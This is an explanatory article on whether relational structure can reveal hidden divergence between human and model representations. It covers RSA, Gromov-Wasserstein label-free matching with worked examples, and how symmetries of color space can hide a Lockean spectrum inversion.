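# Can relational structure alone reveal hidden divergence between model and human representations?

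## How two systems can behave alike and represent differently

The inverted spectrum is a thought experiment about two people who use color words in the same way although their color experiences are swapped. John Locke described a version in 1689, in which a violet produces in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa. Each man would have learned to say "blue" for whatever idea violets gave him and "yellow" for whatever idea marigolds gave him, so both would sort flowers correctly and neither would notice a difference. Locke thought nobody could discover the swap, because no one can enter another person's body and look. He also doubted that such swaps happen often and thought that proving one would be of little use.

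Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers now use data to study a broader form of the question. In *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) trace it back to Locke and ask to what extent the internal representations of two information-processing systems agree. A representation here is an internal state of a person, an animal or a network that stands for an item such as a color or an object. In a brain or an artificial neural network, it is a pattern of activity, and having one does not imply consciousness.

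Locke's worry applies to a network without any appeal to experience. A network that names colored patches as people do produces one pattern of activity for a red patch and another for a green patch, and its last layer turns these patterns into words. If we exchange the two patterns and rewire the last layer so that each pattern leads to the other word, the network still names every patch correctly, and no naming test could detect the change. Taniguchi, Oizumi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Constructive Approach to Bidirectional Influence between Qualia Structure and Language Emergence* that the meanings of two words may likewise be swapped between two speakers who never notice. The researchers think this is rather likely.

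A hidden divergence is a difference between two systems' representations that does not show in the behavioral tests applied to them. Differences in naming also don't reliably indicate differences in representation, since two people may see a shade alike but have learned different words for it.

One proposal for finding hidden divergences is to compare the relations among items. Researchers record how similar every pair of items is in each system, discard the items' names, and test whether the two patterns of similarity still match in the expected way. This is called label-free matching, or "unsupervised alignment" in the technical literature. A label is any outside knowledge of which items in the two systems are the same stimulus or word.

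### The dissimilarity matrix

The full pattern of how similar a system's representations are to one another is its similarity structure, and the usual way to write one down is a dissimilarity matrix: a table with one number for each pair of items. A classic example comes from the psychologist Gösta Ekman, who in 1954 published similarity ratings for 14 colors. According to R Documentation's *Ekman data set*, 31 people rated every pair on a five-point scale that ran from 0 (no similarity) to 4 (identical). Voteview (2003), a political-science website that set the data as homework, gives the complete table with similarities from 0 to 100. Subtracting each similarity from 100 turns it into a dissimilarity. For four of the colors the result is:

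| | Blue | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0 | 91 | 96 | 86 |
| Green | 91 | 0 | 92 | 99 |
| Yellow | 96 | 92 | 0 | 72 |
| Red | 86 | 99 | 72 | 0 |

The stimuli had wavelengths of 445, 504, 600 and 674 nanometers. The color names come from the table, though many people would call 600 nanometers orange. Each color has a dissimilarity of zero to itself, and the lower left half repeats the upper right, so four colors yield six separate numbers, and *n* items yield *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Yellow and red are the closest pair, and green and red are the most distant.

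Asking people for ratings is the most direct way to fill such a table, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, used 93 colors, which make 4,278 pairs, or 4,371 if each color is also paired with itself. No participant rated more than 162 pairs, so the researchers pooled the ratings of many people, and their matrices describe groups. This matters for Locke's question, which was about two individuals.

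Researchers can instead collect odd-one-out choices, in which a participant looks at three items and picks the one that fits least well with the others, implying that the remaining two are the most similar pair. There are too many combinations to test them all (93 colors make 129,766 triplets), so researchers fit an embedding to the choices they have. An embedding places the items as points in a space so that distance represents dissimilarity. The fitting procedure moves the points until their distances predict as many of the choices as possible. Researchers then use these distances to fill in the matrix, including the entries for pairs that no participant saw together. They can also fit an embedding to ratings. Kawakita and colleagues fitted points in a 20-dimensional space to their ratings and took the straight-line distances between the points.

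Researchers can also build a matrix from activity inside the system. They show a person a picture in a brain scanner, or feed it to a network, and record the activity as a list of numbers, one for each measured spot in the brain or each unit in a layer. That list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) define the dissimilarity of two activity patterns as the distance between their points, and they characterize a representation by the geometry of all the points together. The matrix can change depending on which distance measure the researcher chooses. One option is straight-line distance; another is one minus the correlation between the two lists, which ignores how strong the activity is overall.

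### Comparing relations instead of states

We can look inside a network, which Locke thought impossible with a person, but that doesn't make its representations easy to compare with another system's. Unit 17 in one network has no particular counterpart in another network, let alone in a monkey's visual cortex, and a list of 4,000 activations has no obvious relation to a list of 300 scanner readings. Placing the two lists side by side doesn't show whether they represent red in the same way.

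In 1970, well before anyone applied the idea to brain scans, the psychologist Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that we should not expect an internal state to resemble the thing it stands for. A person's internal state when seeing a square need not be square, but it should be more like their state when seeing a rectangle than their state when tasting a persimmon. Shepard called this a second-order isomorphism, meaning that relations among things correspond to relations among the states that stand for them, even if the things and states themselves have nothing in common. The same reasoning applies to two minds, or to a mind and a machine. Their states for red may be impossible to compare directly, but we can compare how far red is from yellow in each system, relative to all the other distances in that system.

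In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) turned this idea into a standard tool of neuroscience. They wanted to test network models against brain data without having to decide which unit of the model corresponds to which channel of the recording. Comparisons between subjects, species or scanning techniques raised similar problems. A dissimilarity matrix avoids the need for such matching because its rows and columns are the stimuli, so any two systems that have received the same 93 stimuli have matrices of the same size.

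Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how two systems represent the same set of items. If *D*(*i*, *j*) is the dissimilarity of items *i* and *j* in one system and *D*′(*i*, *j*) is their dissimilarity in the other, the RSA score is the correlation between *D* and *D*′ across all pairs. A score near 1 means that pairs far apart in one system tend to be far apart in the other.

The comparison works only because someone has already lined up the rows. RSA is a labeled comparison: the entry for red and yellow in one matrix meets the entry for red and yellow in the other, and so my "red" meets your "red" before the calculation starts. Kawakita and colleagues object that nothing guarantees this pairing when the topic is experience. My "red" might correspond to your "green", or to something between your "orange" and your "pink". They leave the pairing open and look for the rearrangement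 *p* of the items that brings *D*(*i*, *j*) as close as possible to *D*′(*p*(*i*), *p*(*j*)), using the labels only afterwards, to check whether red went to red. (Finding that rearrangement among all the possible ones takes an algorithm of its own.)

Using labels is fine for many purposes. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether two vision networks treat the same photographs alike can use the fact that the photographs are the same. But it is hard to tell from a labeled score how two systems differ.

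### Three kinds of divergence

Ekman's four colors can illustrate two of these differences. The table below lists the six dissimilarities between the colors, followed by the values for two imaginary systems. In the first, the states for red and green are swapped. In the second, only the distance between yellow and red has increased.

| Pair | Ekman's values | Red and green exchanged | Yellow–red stretched |
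|---|---|---|---|
| Blue–green | 91 | 86 | 91 |
| Blue–yellow | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Blue–red | 86 | 91 | 86 |
| Green–yellow | 92 | 72 | 92 |
| Green–red | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Yellow–red | 72 | 92 | 80 |

The exchange rearranges the items, so the second system has exactly the same six numbers as the original, in different rows. An inversion is a systematic rearrangement in which one system's state for each item plays the role that some other item's state plays in the other system. The ordinary correlation between Ekman's values and the exchanged ones is 0.07, so RSA detects a difference but cannot identify what it is. Two systems with no structure in common could also score 0.07, whereas these two have identical structure, and trying the possible pairings would reveal that green in one matches red in the other perfectly. Both methods would miss an exchange that left every distance unchanged, because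 the two columns would be identical. Whether human color space permits such an exchange depends on how symmetric it is.

Stretching the yellow–red distance is a local distortion, which changes the scale of one part of the map but keeps every item in its place. The ordinary correlation with Ekman's values is 0.98. Many studies use a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the dissimilarities from smallest to largest. The rank correlation here is 1, because yellow and red remain the closest pair.

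In the remaining kind of divergence, two systems agree on broad categories but one loses the fine distinctions. Ekman's other colors include three from the blue end of the spectrum (465, 472 and 490 nanometers) and three from the orange end (610, 628 and 651). A crude system's matrix might contain only two numbers, a small one for any two colors from the same end and a large one for any two from opposite ends. It would still have a correlation of 0.96 with the human ratings of these six colors. But people find 465 and 472 nanometers much closer to each other (19) than 465 and 490 (53), while the crude system puts the same distance between any two colors from the same end.

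Scores like this also occur outside toy examples. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) warn that even a correlation of 0.9 can reflect agreement about coarse categories alone, with no match between individual items. They compared human ratings of the 93 colors with distances in LAB, a standard color space used in imaging. The rank correlation was 0.71, which alone would give no reason to suspect a mismatch. But label-free matching paired only four of the 93 colors (4.3%) with themselves, when guessing would get about one. It also failed to place similar colors near each other, so the mismatch was not limited to fine detail.

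All three kinds of difference usually show up in the matrix, but a difference in how two systems arrive at their representations may not. This is a drawback of Shepard's move from states to relations. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) demonstrate it in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* with two simulated systems that process imaginary birds and bicycles, each described by two features. In one system, the dissimilarity of two objects depends on the straight-line distance between their feature values; in the other, it depends on the angle between them. Distance and angle happened to be related for the birds and bicycles the researchers had chosen, so the two matrices correlated strongly. When the same systems processed dogs and airplanes, the correlation was low. A matrix describes a system's response to one set of items, so a good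 match on that set may reflect the choice of items as much as any similarity between the systems.

### Hidden from which test?

Locke's two men agree on color names, but Locke did not consider whether they would also agree on how similar a violet is to a rose. Their answers could well differ. Swapping red and green in Ekman's data would make yellow more similar to green than to red. A person whose experiences of red and green were swapped would use every color word correctly but still give odd similarity ratings.

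Someone who rates yellow and red at 1 on a scale from 0 to 4 is producing behavior, just like someone who names a color "red". MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, lists explicit dissimilarity judgments among the behavioral data that can fill a matrix, along with how often people confuse two items and how long they take to choose between them. A report that "behavioral tests" missed a divergence is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which tests. Naming 93 colors produces only 93 answers, many of which will be the same word. Rating every pair of those colors produces 4,278 numbers, which will reveal many differences that naming leaves hidden.

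Task accuracy is a weak check on whether a model represents things as people do. Muttenthaler and colleagues review studies in which better performance brought no better agreement with human similarity judgments, and more accurate object-recognition models often agreed with people less. In one of these studies, most vision models initially agreed poorly with human judgments, but a learned linear transformation, which stretches and rotates the whole representation space, could close much of the gap. This suggests that the models already represented many of the distinctions people make but weighted them differently than people do.

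Kawakita and colleagues caution in their 2025 study that similarity judgments may contain semantic or other cognitive information besides experience. A participant who knows that orange lies between red and yellow can give sensible ratings while barely looking at the colors. This concern applies especially to language models. In the 2024 study, GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, received each color as a HEX code, the six-character string web designers use to specify a shade, and rated every pair. This gave the researchers a complete matrix without recording any activations. The ratings could resemble human ones even if the patterns of activity that the HEX codes produce inside the network are arranged quite differently. Such a divergence would not be visible in naming, accuracy or ratings, and detecting it would require a matrix of distances between the activations themselves.

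## How items are matched without labels

For three items, we can find the best label-free match by hand.

### A reversal among three items

Suppose three stimuli A, B and C lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 3 in one system. They might be three shades of gray that a person sees as growing lighter in unequal steps. A and B are 1 apart, B and C are 2 apart, and A and C are 3 apart. In another system, A, B and C evoke states x, y and z at positions 0, 2 and 3, so x and y are 2 apart, y and z are 1 apart, and x and z are 3 apart.

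With the labels in place, RSA compares the distances 1, 2, 3 with 2, 1, 3 and gives a rank correlation of 0.5. This score shows that the two sets of distances differ, but not how, because a system in which only A and B had traded places would also score 0.5.

Now we ignore which stimulus evoked which state. A lies at distances 1 and 3 from the other two items, and z is the only state with those distances. B has distances 1 and 2, like y, and C has distances 2 and 3, like x. If we pair A with z, B with y and C with x, all three distances agree exactly. Matching without labels therefore reveals that the second system has the same structure as the first, but in reverse order.

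The uneven spacing makes this possible. If the positions were 0, 1 and 2, A and C would have the same two distances to the other items, so the reversed and straight pairings would fit equally well.

*Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (Roads and Love, 2019) describes the same principle for concepts such as "dog" or "compass". Each concept's similarities to all the others form a signature, which should be the same among images as among words. With real data the signatures never agree exactly, because ratings and recordings contain noise. The best match for one item then depends on how all the other items are matched, so we need a single number for how badly a whole set of matches fits.

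### The Gromov-Wasserstein objective

The number that most recent studies use is the Gromov-Wasserstein distance (GWD):

GWD = min over Γ of Σ (*D*(*i*, *j*) − *D*′(*k*, *l*))² Γ(*i*, *k*) Γ(*j*, *l*)

*D* and *D*′ are the two dissimilarity matrices. The sum runs over all items *i* and *j* in one system and all items *k* and *l* in the other. Γ is the transport plan, a table with a row for each item of one system and a column for each item of the other. Its entry Γ(*i*, *k*) is the strength of the match between *i* and *k*.

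The product Γ(*i*, *k*) Γ(*j*, *l*) is large only when the plan matches *i* to *k* and *j* to *l*. The distance between *i* and *j* should then equal the distance between *k* and *l*, and the squared difference adds to the objective. If the plan doesn't match *i* to *k*, the term is zero whatever the difference.

Without constraints, a table of zeros would minimize the cost. The plan's entries therefore can't be negative, and each row and column must add up to a fixed weight for its item. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) gives all items the same weight, as most studies do. With *n* items on each side, every row and column then adds up to 1/*n*, and the whole table adds up to 1. The column sums prevent a plan from matching everything in one system to a single item in the other.

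The name comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a supply to where it belongs as efficiently as possible. Ordinary (Wasserstein) transport uses the distance between *i* and *k* themselves, so both must lie in one common space. The Gromov-Wasserstein version compares only distances within one system with distances within the other, so it doesn't need a common space. According to OTT-JAX's *Gromov-Wasserstein*, a tutorial for a software library, Facundo Mémoli proposed it in 2011.

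A strict one-to-one pairing is a plan with a single nonzero entry, 1/*n*, in each row and column. The method also allows plans that split an item's weight among several partners. *Optimal transport for automatic alignment of untargeted metabolomic data*, which applies the method to chemical measurements, explains that there are too many one-to-one plans to search efficiently, and that allowing fractions turns the search into a problem with continuous quantities. An algorithm can then improve a plan by small adjustments.

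In the three-item example, each match has a weight of 1/3. Under the pairing A–x, B–y, C–z, the distance between A and B is off by 1, and so is the distance between B and C. The sum counts both pairs twice, once in each order, and each count has a weight of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the cost is 4/9. The costs of all six pairings are:

| Pairing | Cost | Rank correlation | Items matched to their own state |
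|---|---|---|---|
| A–z, B–y, C–x | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A–x, B–y, C–z | 4/9 | 0.5 | 3 |
| A–y, B–z, C–x | 4/9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A–x, B–z, C–y | 12/9 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A–y, B–x, C–z | 12/9 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A–z, B–x, C–y | 16/9 | −1 | 0 |

The reversed pairing has a mismatch of 0, the lowest possible, so the GWD between these two systems is 0 even though their RSA score is middling.

Published GWD values are not always on the same scale. Strictly speaking, the sum is a cost, and the distance is half the square root of its minimum. *Variants of Gromov-Wasserstein*, part of the documentation for another library, CAJAL, explains that only the square root satisfies the triangle inequality, which any true distance must obey. CAJAL reports the distance, while some other libraries report the cost, which the studies of colors and objects call the GWD.

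### Why the search is hard

Three items allow six pairings, and *n* items allow *n*! = 1 × 2 × … × *n*. Ekman's 14 colors allow about 87 billion, and 93 colors allow about 10¹⁴⁴, which is far too many for a brute-force search. Kawakita and colleagues note in their 2025 study that some earlier work relied on this kind of search.

Multiplying out the square in the objective shows what sort of problem this is. The squares of *D* and *D*′ contribute the same amount under every plan, because the constraints fix the row and column sums. Only the product of *D* and *D*′ depends on the plan. Minimizing the cost therefore means maximizing

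Σ *D*(*i*, *j*) *D*′(*k*, *l*) Γ(*i*, *k*) Γ(*j*, *l*),

which is large when long distances in one system meet long distances in the other. For one-to-one plans this is the quadratic assignment problem. Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann posed it in 1957 for the placing of factories, where the cost of a site for one plant depends on where its trading partners go. No known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

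Allowing fractional plans doesn't remove the difficulty, because the cost is not convex. With a convex cost, going downhill from any starting point leads to the minimum. Here, the pairing A–x, B–y, C–z has a cost of 4/9 and the reversed pairing has a cost of 0, but an equal blend of the two has a cost of 20/9. An algorithm that moves gradually from one pairing to the other would first have to make the fit much worse.

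To see why, suppose an algorithm has matched A–x, B–y and C–z and is considering a new partner for A. It compares A's distances to A, B and C (0, 1 and 3) with each candidate's distances to their current partners x, y and z. For x these are 0, 2 and 3, so the average squared difference is 1/3. For z they are 3, 1 and 0, so the average is 6. z therefore looks much worse than x, even though it is the right partner for A. It would look right only if C had already moved to x, but that move also looks bad until A has moved to z.

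This pairing is a local optimum, meaning that any small permitted change raises the objective, although a better plan exists. In this example all six pairings are local optima, even the worst. An algorithm that only takes steps that lower the objective will stay at the first pairing it reaches, so its result depends on where it starts.

### Running the search

The usual procedure deals with local optima by blurring the problem and by starting over many times.

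Before the search, researchers put the two matrices on a common scale. In their 2024 study, Kawakita and colleagues rescaled every matrix to run from 0 to 1, so that human ratings from 0 to 7 could be compared with color-space distances in different units. The three-item matrices both have a maximum of 3, so rescaling divides all their costs by 9 and keeps the order of the pairings. A common scale is even more necessary when the two matrices come from different tasks. In *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*, Liao, Sawayama and Xiao (2024) had 16 people arrange 72 pictures of materials on a screen and then describe the same pictures in writing. One matrix held distances on the screen, and the other held distances between numerical encodings of the descriptions. If one system compresses long distances and the other doesn't, their matrices will still differ after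 rescaling, and the cost will include that difference.

The blurring comes from an extra term in the objective. Instead of the cost alone, the algorithm minimizes

cost − ε *H*(Γ), with *H*(Γ) = −Σ Γ(*i*, *k*) log Γ(*i*, *k*).

*H* is the entropy of the plan, which is high when the plan spreads each item's weight over many partners and low when it commits to one. The number ε sets how much entropy counts. If ε is high, the best plan matches every item a little with every possible partner. In the three-item example, after rescaling, a completely even plan scores better than the perfect match once ε exceeds about 0.27. If ε is very low, the plans become sharp but the ridges return. At intermediate values, the smoothing can flatten minor traps while the plan still shows which items match.

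For a given ε, the algorithm searches in rounds. In each round, it uses the current plan to calculate, for every possible pair of items, how well their distances agree if all other matches stay the same. This calculation gave 1/3 for A–x and 6 for A–z. The results form an ordinary table of transport costs. With the entropy term included, a fast method finds the best plan for such a table by rescaling rows and columns in turn until all the sums are right. The new plan replaces the old one, and the rounds continue until the plan stops changing.

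To create the starting plan for each search, Takahashi and colleagues fill the table with random numbers between 0 and 1 and adjust them to satisfy the constraints. They run 500 searches, each with a new random plan and a different ε. Kawakita and colleagues also ran 500 searches in 2024, with ε between 0.0001 and 0.1, and their 2025 study used 200.

The researchers then keep the plan with the lowest cost. They leave the entropy term out of this cost because it rewards spread-out plans more when ε is higher. None of the steps so far uses labels. The plan they keep is the best of those found, but not necessarily the best possible.

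Many of these studies use GWTune, a free toolbox from Masafumi Oizumi's laboratory at the University of Tokyo. *Unsupervised Alignment in Neuroscience* introduces the toolbox and provides a guide to the method. GWTune uses two existing programs, Optuna to pick the values of ε to try and Python Optimal Transport to perform each search. In Takahashi and colleagues' study, Optuna used the results of earlier runs to choose promising values for later ones. The software's home page, *Toolbox for Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport (GWTune)*, calls this tuning "essential" for finding good solutions. GWTune's tutorials include ratings of 93 colors, judgments of 1,854 objects, recordings from the visual cortex of mice and activations of vision networks.

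### Bringing the labels back

Researchers bring the labels back once the plan is final. For each item in one system, they find the largest entry in its row of the plan and check whether that entry's column belongs to the same item. The matching rate is the share of items for which it does.

If we paired *n* items at random, we would get one right on average, whatever *n* is. The chance level is therefore 1/*n*, or 1.08% for 93 colors. With three items it is a third, since the six pairings in the table above have 1, 3, 0, 1, 1 and 0 correct matches (last column), an average of one.

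The reversed pairing also gets one item right, because B lies in the middle and is still matched with itself. Its matching rate is at chance even though its fit is perfect. A low matching rate can therefore mean very different things depending on the fit, and researchers have to look at the plan to see which items were matched. If the items are listed in the same order on both sides, the large entries in the table lie on the diagonal when every item is matched with itself, and on the opposite diagonal when the matching is completely reversed.

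*Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations* (Takeda, Abe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several patterns that a plan can show when the labeled correlation is high. Researchers cannot tell these patterns apart using RSA. In the first, every item matches itself. In the second, most items match themselves but a few trade places, so an apple in one brain corresponds to a peach in the other while a cat still corresponds to a cat. In the third, items match only by category, so an apple can match any fruit. In the fourth, which the paper's researchers call a shifted mapping, nearly every item matches a consistent but different partner.

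Because the matching rate is all or nothing for each item, it can drop abruptly. A plan that matches every shade of blue to the neighboring shade scores zero, just like one that matches blues to oranges. Researchers therefore often add more lenient measures. The top-*k* matching rate counts an item as correct if its true counterpart is among its *k* strongest matches. For 93 colors, the chance level is 3.2% with *k* = 3 and 5.4% with *k* = 5. Takeda and colleagues point out that the top-*k* rate helps only if the plan spreads its weight, because in a sharp plan each item has one strong match and no meaningful runner-up. They suggest using a higher ε to make the measure smoother. Takahashi and colleagues also report a category matching rate, which accepts any partner from the right category, such as any animal for a dog.

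The average chance level doesn't show how much a single result can vary by chance. For example, a random pairing of 93 items gets four or more right about 2% of the time. Kawakita and colleagues used random pairings to estimate the range that covers 95% of chance results, and Takahashi and colleagues generated 1,000 random plans for the same purpose.

The choice among runs also affects what counts as chance. Takahashi and colleagues report the plan with the lowest objective value, but they also report the plan with the highest matching rate among all 500, because the matching rate varies so much that the first plan can score poorly by chance. Picking a plan by its matching rate uses the labels. For 93 items, the best of 500 random pairings will usually get at least five right, which is about five times the ordinary chance level. To account for this, the researchers simulate the whole selection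 by generating 500 random plans, recording the best score, and repeating this 1,000 times. This comparison fairly tests whether the search produced a good plan at all, but it doesn't show that someone without labels could have recognized that plan. The result for the plan with the lowest objective value addresses that question.

In *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) use a stricter standard for matching images to text. They report the average over several random starts instead of the best one, since nobody could identify the best start without known pairs. They also use a measure suited to very large sets, where exact matches are rare: the fraction of candidates that lie closer to each item than its true partner does. This fraction averages 0 for a perfect match and 0.5 for a random one.

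### Other ways to search

Gromov-Wasserstein matching mainly assumes that corresponding distances are about equal after rescaling and that every item has a counterpart that should receive all of its weight. Other methods relax one of these assumptions or add others that make the search easier.

The second assumption is easier to drop. "Unbalanced" versions of the method loosen the constraints on row and column sums, so an item without a good counterpart can stay partly or wholly unmatched. This was necessary in the metabolomic study because its two datasets shared only some chemicals. In comparisons of humans and models, both have usually received the same stimuli, so equal weights are a natural choice.

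ABSURDIST, which Robert Goldstone and Brian Rogosky published in 2002, is an early program for matching concepts by their relations alone. It is a small network with one unit for every possible correspondence between a concept in one system and a concept in the other. A unit becomes more active when the distances between its concepts and those of other active units agree across the two systems. It becomes less active when another unit for the same concept is active, which builds in the assumption that each concept has one counterpart. After many rounds of updating, the units that remain active form the match. The support a unit receives is calculated much as it was for A–x and A–z above, and the units in a wrong set of correspondences can likewise keep each other active.

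Roads and Love assume less about the similarity values. They score a pairing by its alignment correlation, which is the rank correlation that RSA would give if that pairing were the true one. Only the order of the similarities matters, so the score doesn't drop if one system compresses long distances. A simple search swaps the partners of two items and keeps the swap if the correlation rises. In the three-item example, swapping the partners of A and C raises the correlation from 0.5 to 1. Each swap moves directly from one pairing to another, so the search avoids the worse blended plans between them. At most two improving swaps lead from any of the six pairings to the best one. With more items, the search can get stuck at a pairing that no single swap improves.

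Roads and Love used swaps only as an illustration and left efficient search to future work. They tested whether the alignment correlation is worth maximizing by sampling up to 10,000 mappings at each level of accuracy and checking whether the more accurate ones scored higher. The relationship between accuracy and score was weak for 10 concepts and nearly perfect for 300. In small sets, some wrong mappings scored higher than the correct one, so even a flawless search would have returned a wrong mapping. The same can happen with the Gromov-Wasserstein cost, since noise can make a wrong pairing fit slightly better than the right one.

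Another option is to treat the task explicitly as a quadratic assignment problem and use specialized solvers. These work best with few items, so current methods for large sets match groups of items first. Schnaus and colleagues' method, GeoWarP, draws a random sample of up to 10,000 items from each system, sorts each sample into 30 clusters and matches the cluster centers. It looks for the pairing with the highest centered kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of how similar two sets of representations are. The researchers prove that this search is a quadratic assignment problem. GeoWarP repeats the clustering and matching 30 times with fresh samples and averages the results. A closely related method, Guy Dar's mini-vec2vec (2025), matches clusters with a swap search from several starting points. When Schnaus and colleagues varied the parts of their own method, the quality of the cluster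 matching mattered most. These methods assume that the two systems share their coarse structure, though their fine structure may differ.

The cluster match is only a starting point for GeoWarP. The main stage is a method called Wasserstein-Procrustes, which works with the coordinates of an embedding instead of a table of distances. It looks for a transport plan *T* and an orthogonal map *W* that together minimize

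Σ *T*(*i*, *j*) ‖*W x*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖²,

where *x*ᵢ and *y*ⱼ are the positions of items in the two embeddings. An orthogonal map can rotate or reflect a space but not stretch it. (If one embedding has more dimensions than the other, the map places the smaller space inside the larger one.) Each half of the problem is easy when the other half is known. Given the pairs, a standard formula yields the best map, and given the map, a standard algorithm finds the best pairs. The method alternates between the two, and GeoWarP does so for 100 rounds.

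On a line, with both sets of points centered on zero, the only two orthogonal maps are leaving the line as it is and flipping it. Flipping it puts x, y and z exactly on C, B and A. So the search in the example shrinks from six pairings to two maps. But if the method starts with the unflipped line, the closest pairing is A–x, B–y, C–z, and the best map for that pairing is again the unflipped line. The alternation then stops without finding the reversal.

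An even plan, which matches each item equally to every item in the other system, is no better as a starting point. It effectively pairs each item with the other system's average, which is zero in centered data, so the plan contains no information about how to rotate. According to Schnaus and colleagues, random starts also fail in practice, which is why GeoWarP matches clusters first.

Orthogonal mapping requires a stronger assumption than Gromov-Wasserstein matching, but the map can be applied to new items that were not used to find it, and the two systems need not have seen the same items. For example, Schnaus and colleagues aligned photographs from one dataset with captions from another. Kawakita and colleagues also compute a rotation, but only after the match, to show both sets of colors in one plot.

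Learned translators replace the fixed type of map with one learned by a neural network. The best-known recent example, vec2vec (2025), translates the embeddings of one text model into those of another. It is trained adversarially. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. The approach assumes that the two collections of embeddings have the same overall distribution and that there are enough examples to learn it. Matching the distributions does not show that individual items are matched correctly, because a flexible translator could reproduce the overall distribution and still send items to the wrong places. When Schnaus and colleagues tried vec2vec on images and text, most of its results were close to random.

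These assumptions largely determine which method suits which data. Wasserstein-Procrustes and learned translators need coordinates. A network produces these for as many items as researchers give it, but people rate only a few dozen or a few thousand items, and researchers must fit an embedding to those ratings to get coordinates. Gromov-Wasserstein matching needs only the two dissimilarity matrices, so it can compare a person's ratings, a mouse's neural activity and a network's activations in the same way.

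## When symmetry hides an inversion

Label-free matching found the reversal of A, B and C because they were unevenly spaced. Suppose they lie at 0, 1 and 2 instead, like three grays that grow lighter in equal steps. B is then 1 away from both A and C, which are 2 apart. If A and C swap places, all three distances stay the same.

In a second system with states x, y and z at 0, 1 and 2, the pairing A–x, B–y, C–z and its reverse, A–z, B–y, C–x, both have a cost of 0. The other four pairings match B with one of the ends and have a cost of 4/9 each. The distances therefore determine B's match but not whether A matches x or z. A better search would not help, because both pairings already have the lowest possible cost. Searches from random starting plans will end at one or the other by chance, with a matching rate of either 100% or 33%.

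A rearrangement that leaves every pairwise dissimilarity unchanged is a structural symmetry, or automorphism. Formally, σ is an automorphism if *D*(σ(*i*), σ(*j*)) = *D*(*i*, *j*) for every pair of items. Leaving every item in place is always an automorphism. If two systems have identical structure, there are as many perfect pairings between them as there are automorphisms, so the pairing is unique only if there are no others. The uneven items have one automorphism and the even items have two. Four items at the corners of a square have eight (four rotations and four reflections), and 14 hues at equal steps around a circle would have 28. If all items are equally far apart, all *n*! rearrangements are automorphisms, and the matrix contains no information about which item is which.

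### Which inversions change the ratings

We can now say exactly when a swap like Locke's would escape notice. Let *s*(*i*) be the state that stimulus *i* evokes in one person. In another person the same stimulus evokes *s*(π(*i*)), the state that the first person has for some other stimulus π(*i*). If *d* is the dissimilarity between two states, and it is the same for both people, their matrices are

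*D*(*i*, *j*) = *d*(*s*(*i*), *s*(*j*))

*D*′(*i*, *j*) = *d*(*s*(π(*i*)), *s*(π(*j*))) = *D*(π(*i*), π(*j*)).

The matrices are equal exactly when *D*(π(*i*), π(*j*)) = *D*(*i*, *j*) for every pair, which is the definition of an automorphism. So the inversion leaves all similarity ratings unchanged if and only if π is an automorphism.

In that case, the researcher has two identical tables, just as with two people who have no inversion between them. RSA, Gromov-Wasserstein matching and any future method would receive the same input in both situations and return the same answer. More participants or more careful ratings wouldn't help.

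If π is not an automorphism, at least one rating changes, and a labeled comparison can detect the change. Exchanging red and green in Ekman's four colors, for example, changed four of the six dissimilarities. Label-free matching can also identify the rearrangement. A perfect match *p* satisfies *D*(*i*, *j*) = *D*′(*p*(*i*), *p*(*j*)) = *D*(π(*p*(*i*)), π(*p*(*j*))), so applying *p* and then π must give an automorphism. If the only automorphism leaves every stimulus in place, *p* undoes π exactly and pairs each stimulus with the one that evokes the same state in the other person. If the stimuli formed the four corners of a square, eight candidates for π would remain, because a square has eight automorphisms.

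The derivation assumes that any two states seem as similar to one person as to the other. If the other person's sense of similarity could also differ in a way that exactly cancels the exchange, any rearrangement would leave the ratings unchanged. *The scrambling theorem* offers a proof, without using symmetries of color space, that every one-to-one scrambling of colors is logically possible. A table of ratings can't rule out such a person. But this case requires two changes that happen to cancel for every pair of colors, whereas an inversion along a symmetry requires only one.

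In 1999 the vision scientist Stephen Palmer proposed a general version of this limit, which he called the isomorphism constraint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia*, Palmer held roughly that science can discover the relations between experiences but not their intrinsic nature. How much this leaves hidden depends on how many symmetries the relations have.

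### Is color space symmetrical?

Besides hue, colors vary in lightness and saturation (how vivid they are). We can write a color as three coordinates (*r*, *y*, *w*), where *r* is positive for reddish and negative for greenish colors, *y* is positive for yellowish and negative for bluish ones, and *w* runs from dark to light. Gray is in the middle of this space.

The simplest reading of Locke's exchange is a half turn of the hue circle, which sends every hue to its opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* explains why other people could detect it. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues and reds. After a half turn, a person would judge the most vivid shades they call "blue" to be lighter than the most vivid shades they call "yellow", and everyone else would disagree.

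Palmer identified three inversions that avoid this problem. The table shows them below the half turn.

| Axes reversed | (*r*, *y*, *w*) becomes | A light, vivid yellow becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Red–green and yellow–blue (half turn) | (−*r*, −*y*, *w*) | A light blue, which cannot be as vivid |
| Red–green | (−*r*, *y*, *w*) | The same yellow |
| Yellow–blue and light–dark | (*r*, −*y*, −*w*) | A dark, vivid blue |
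| All three | (−*r*, −*y*, −*w*) | A dark, vivid blue |

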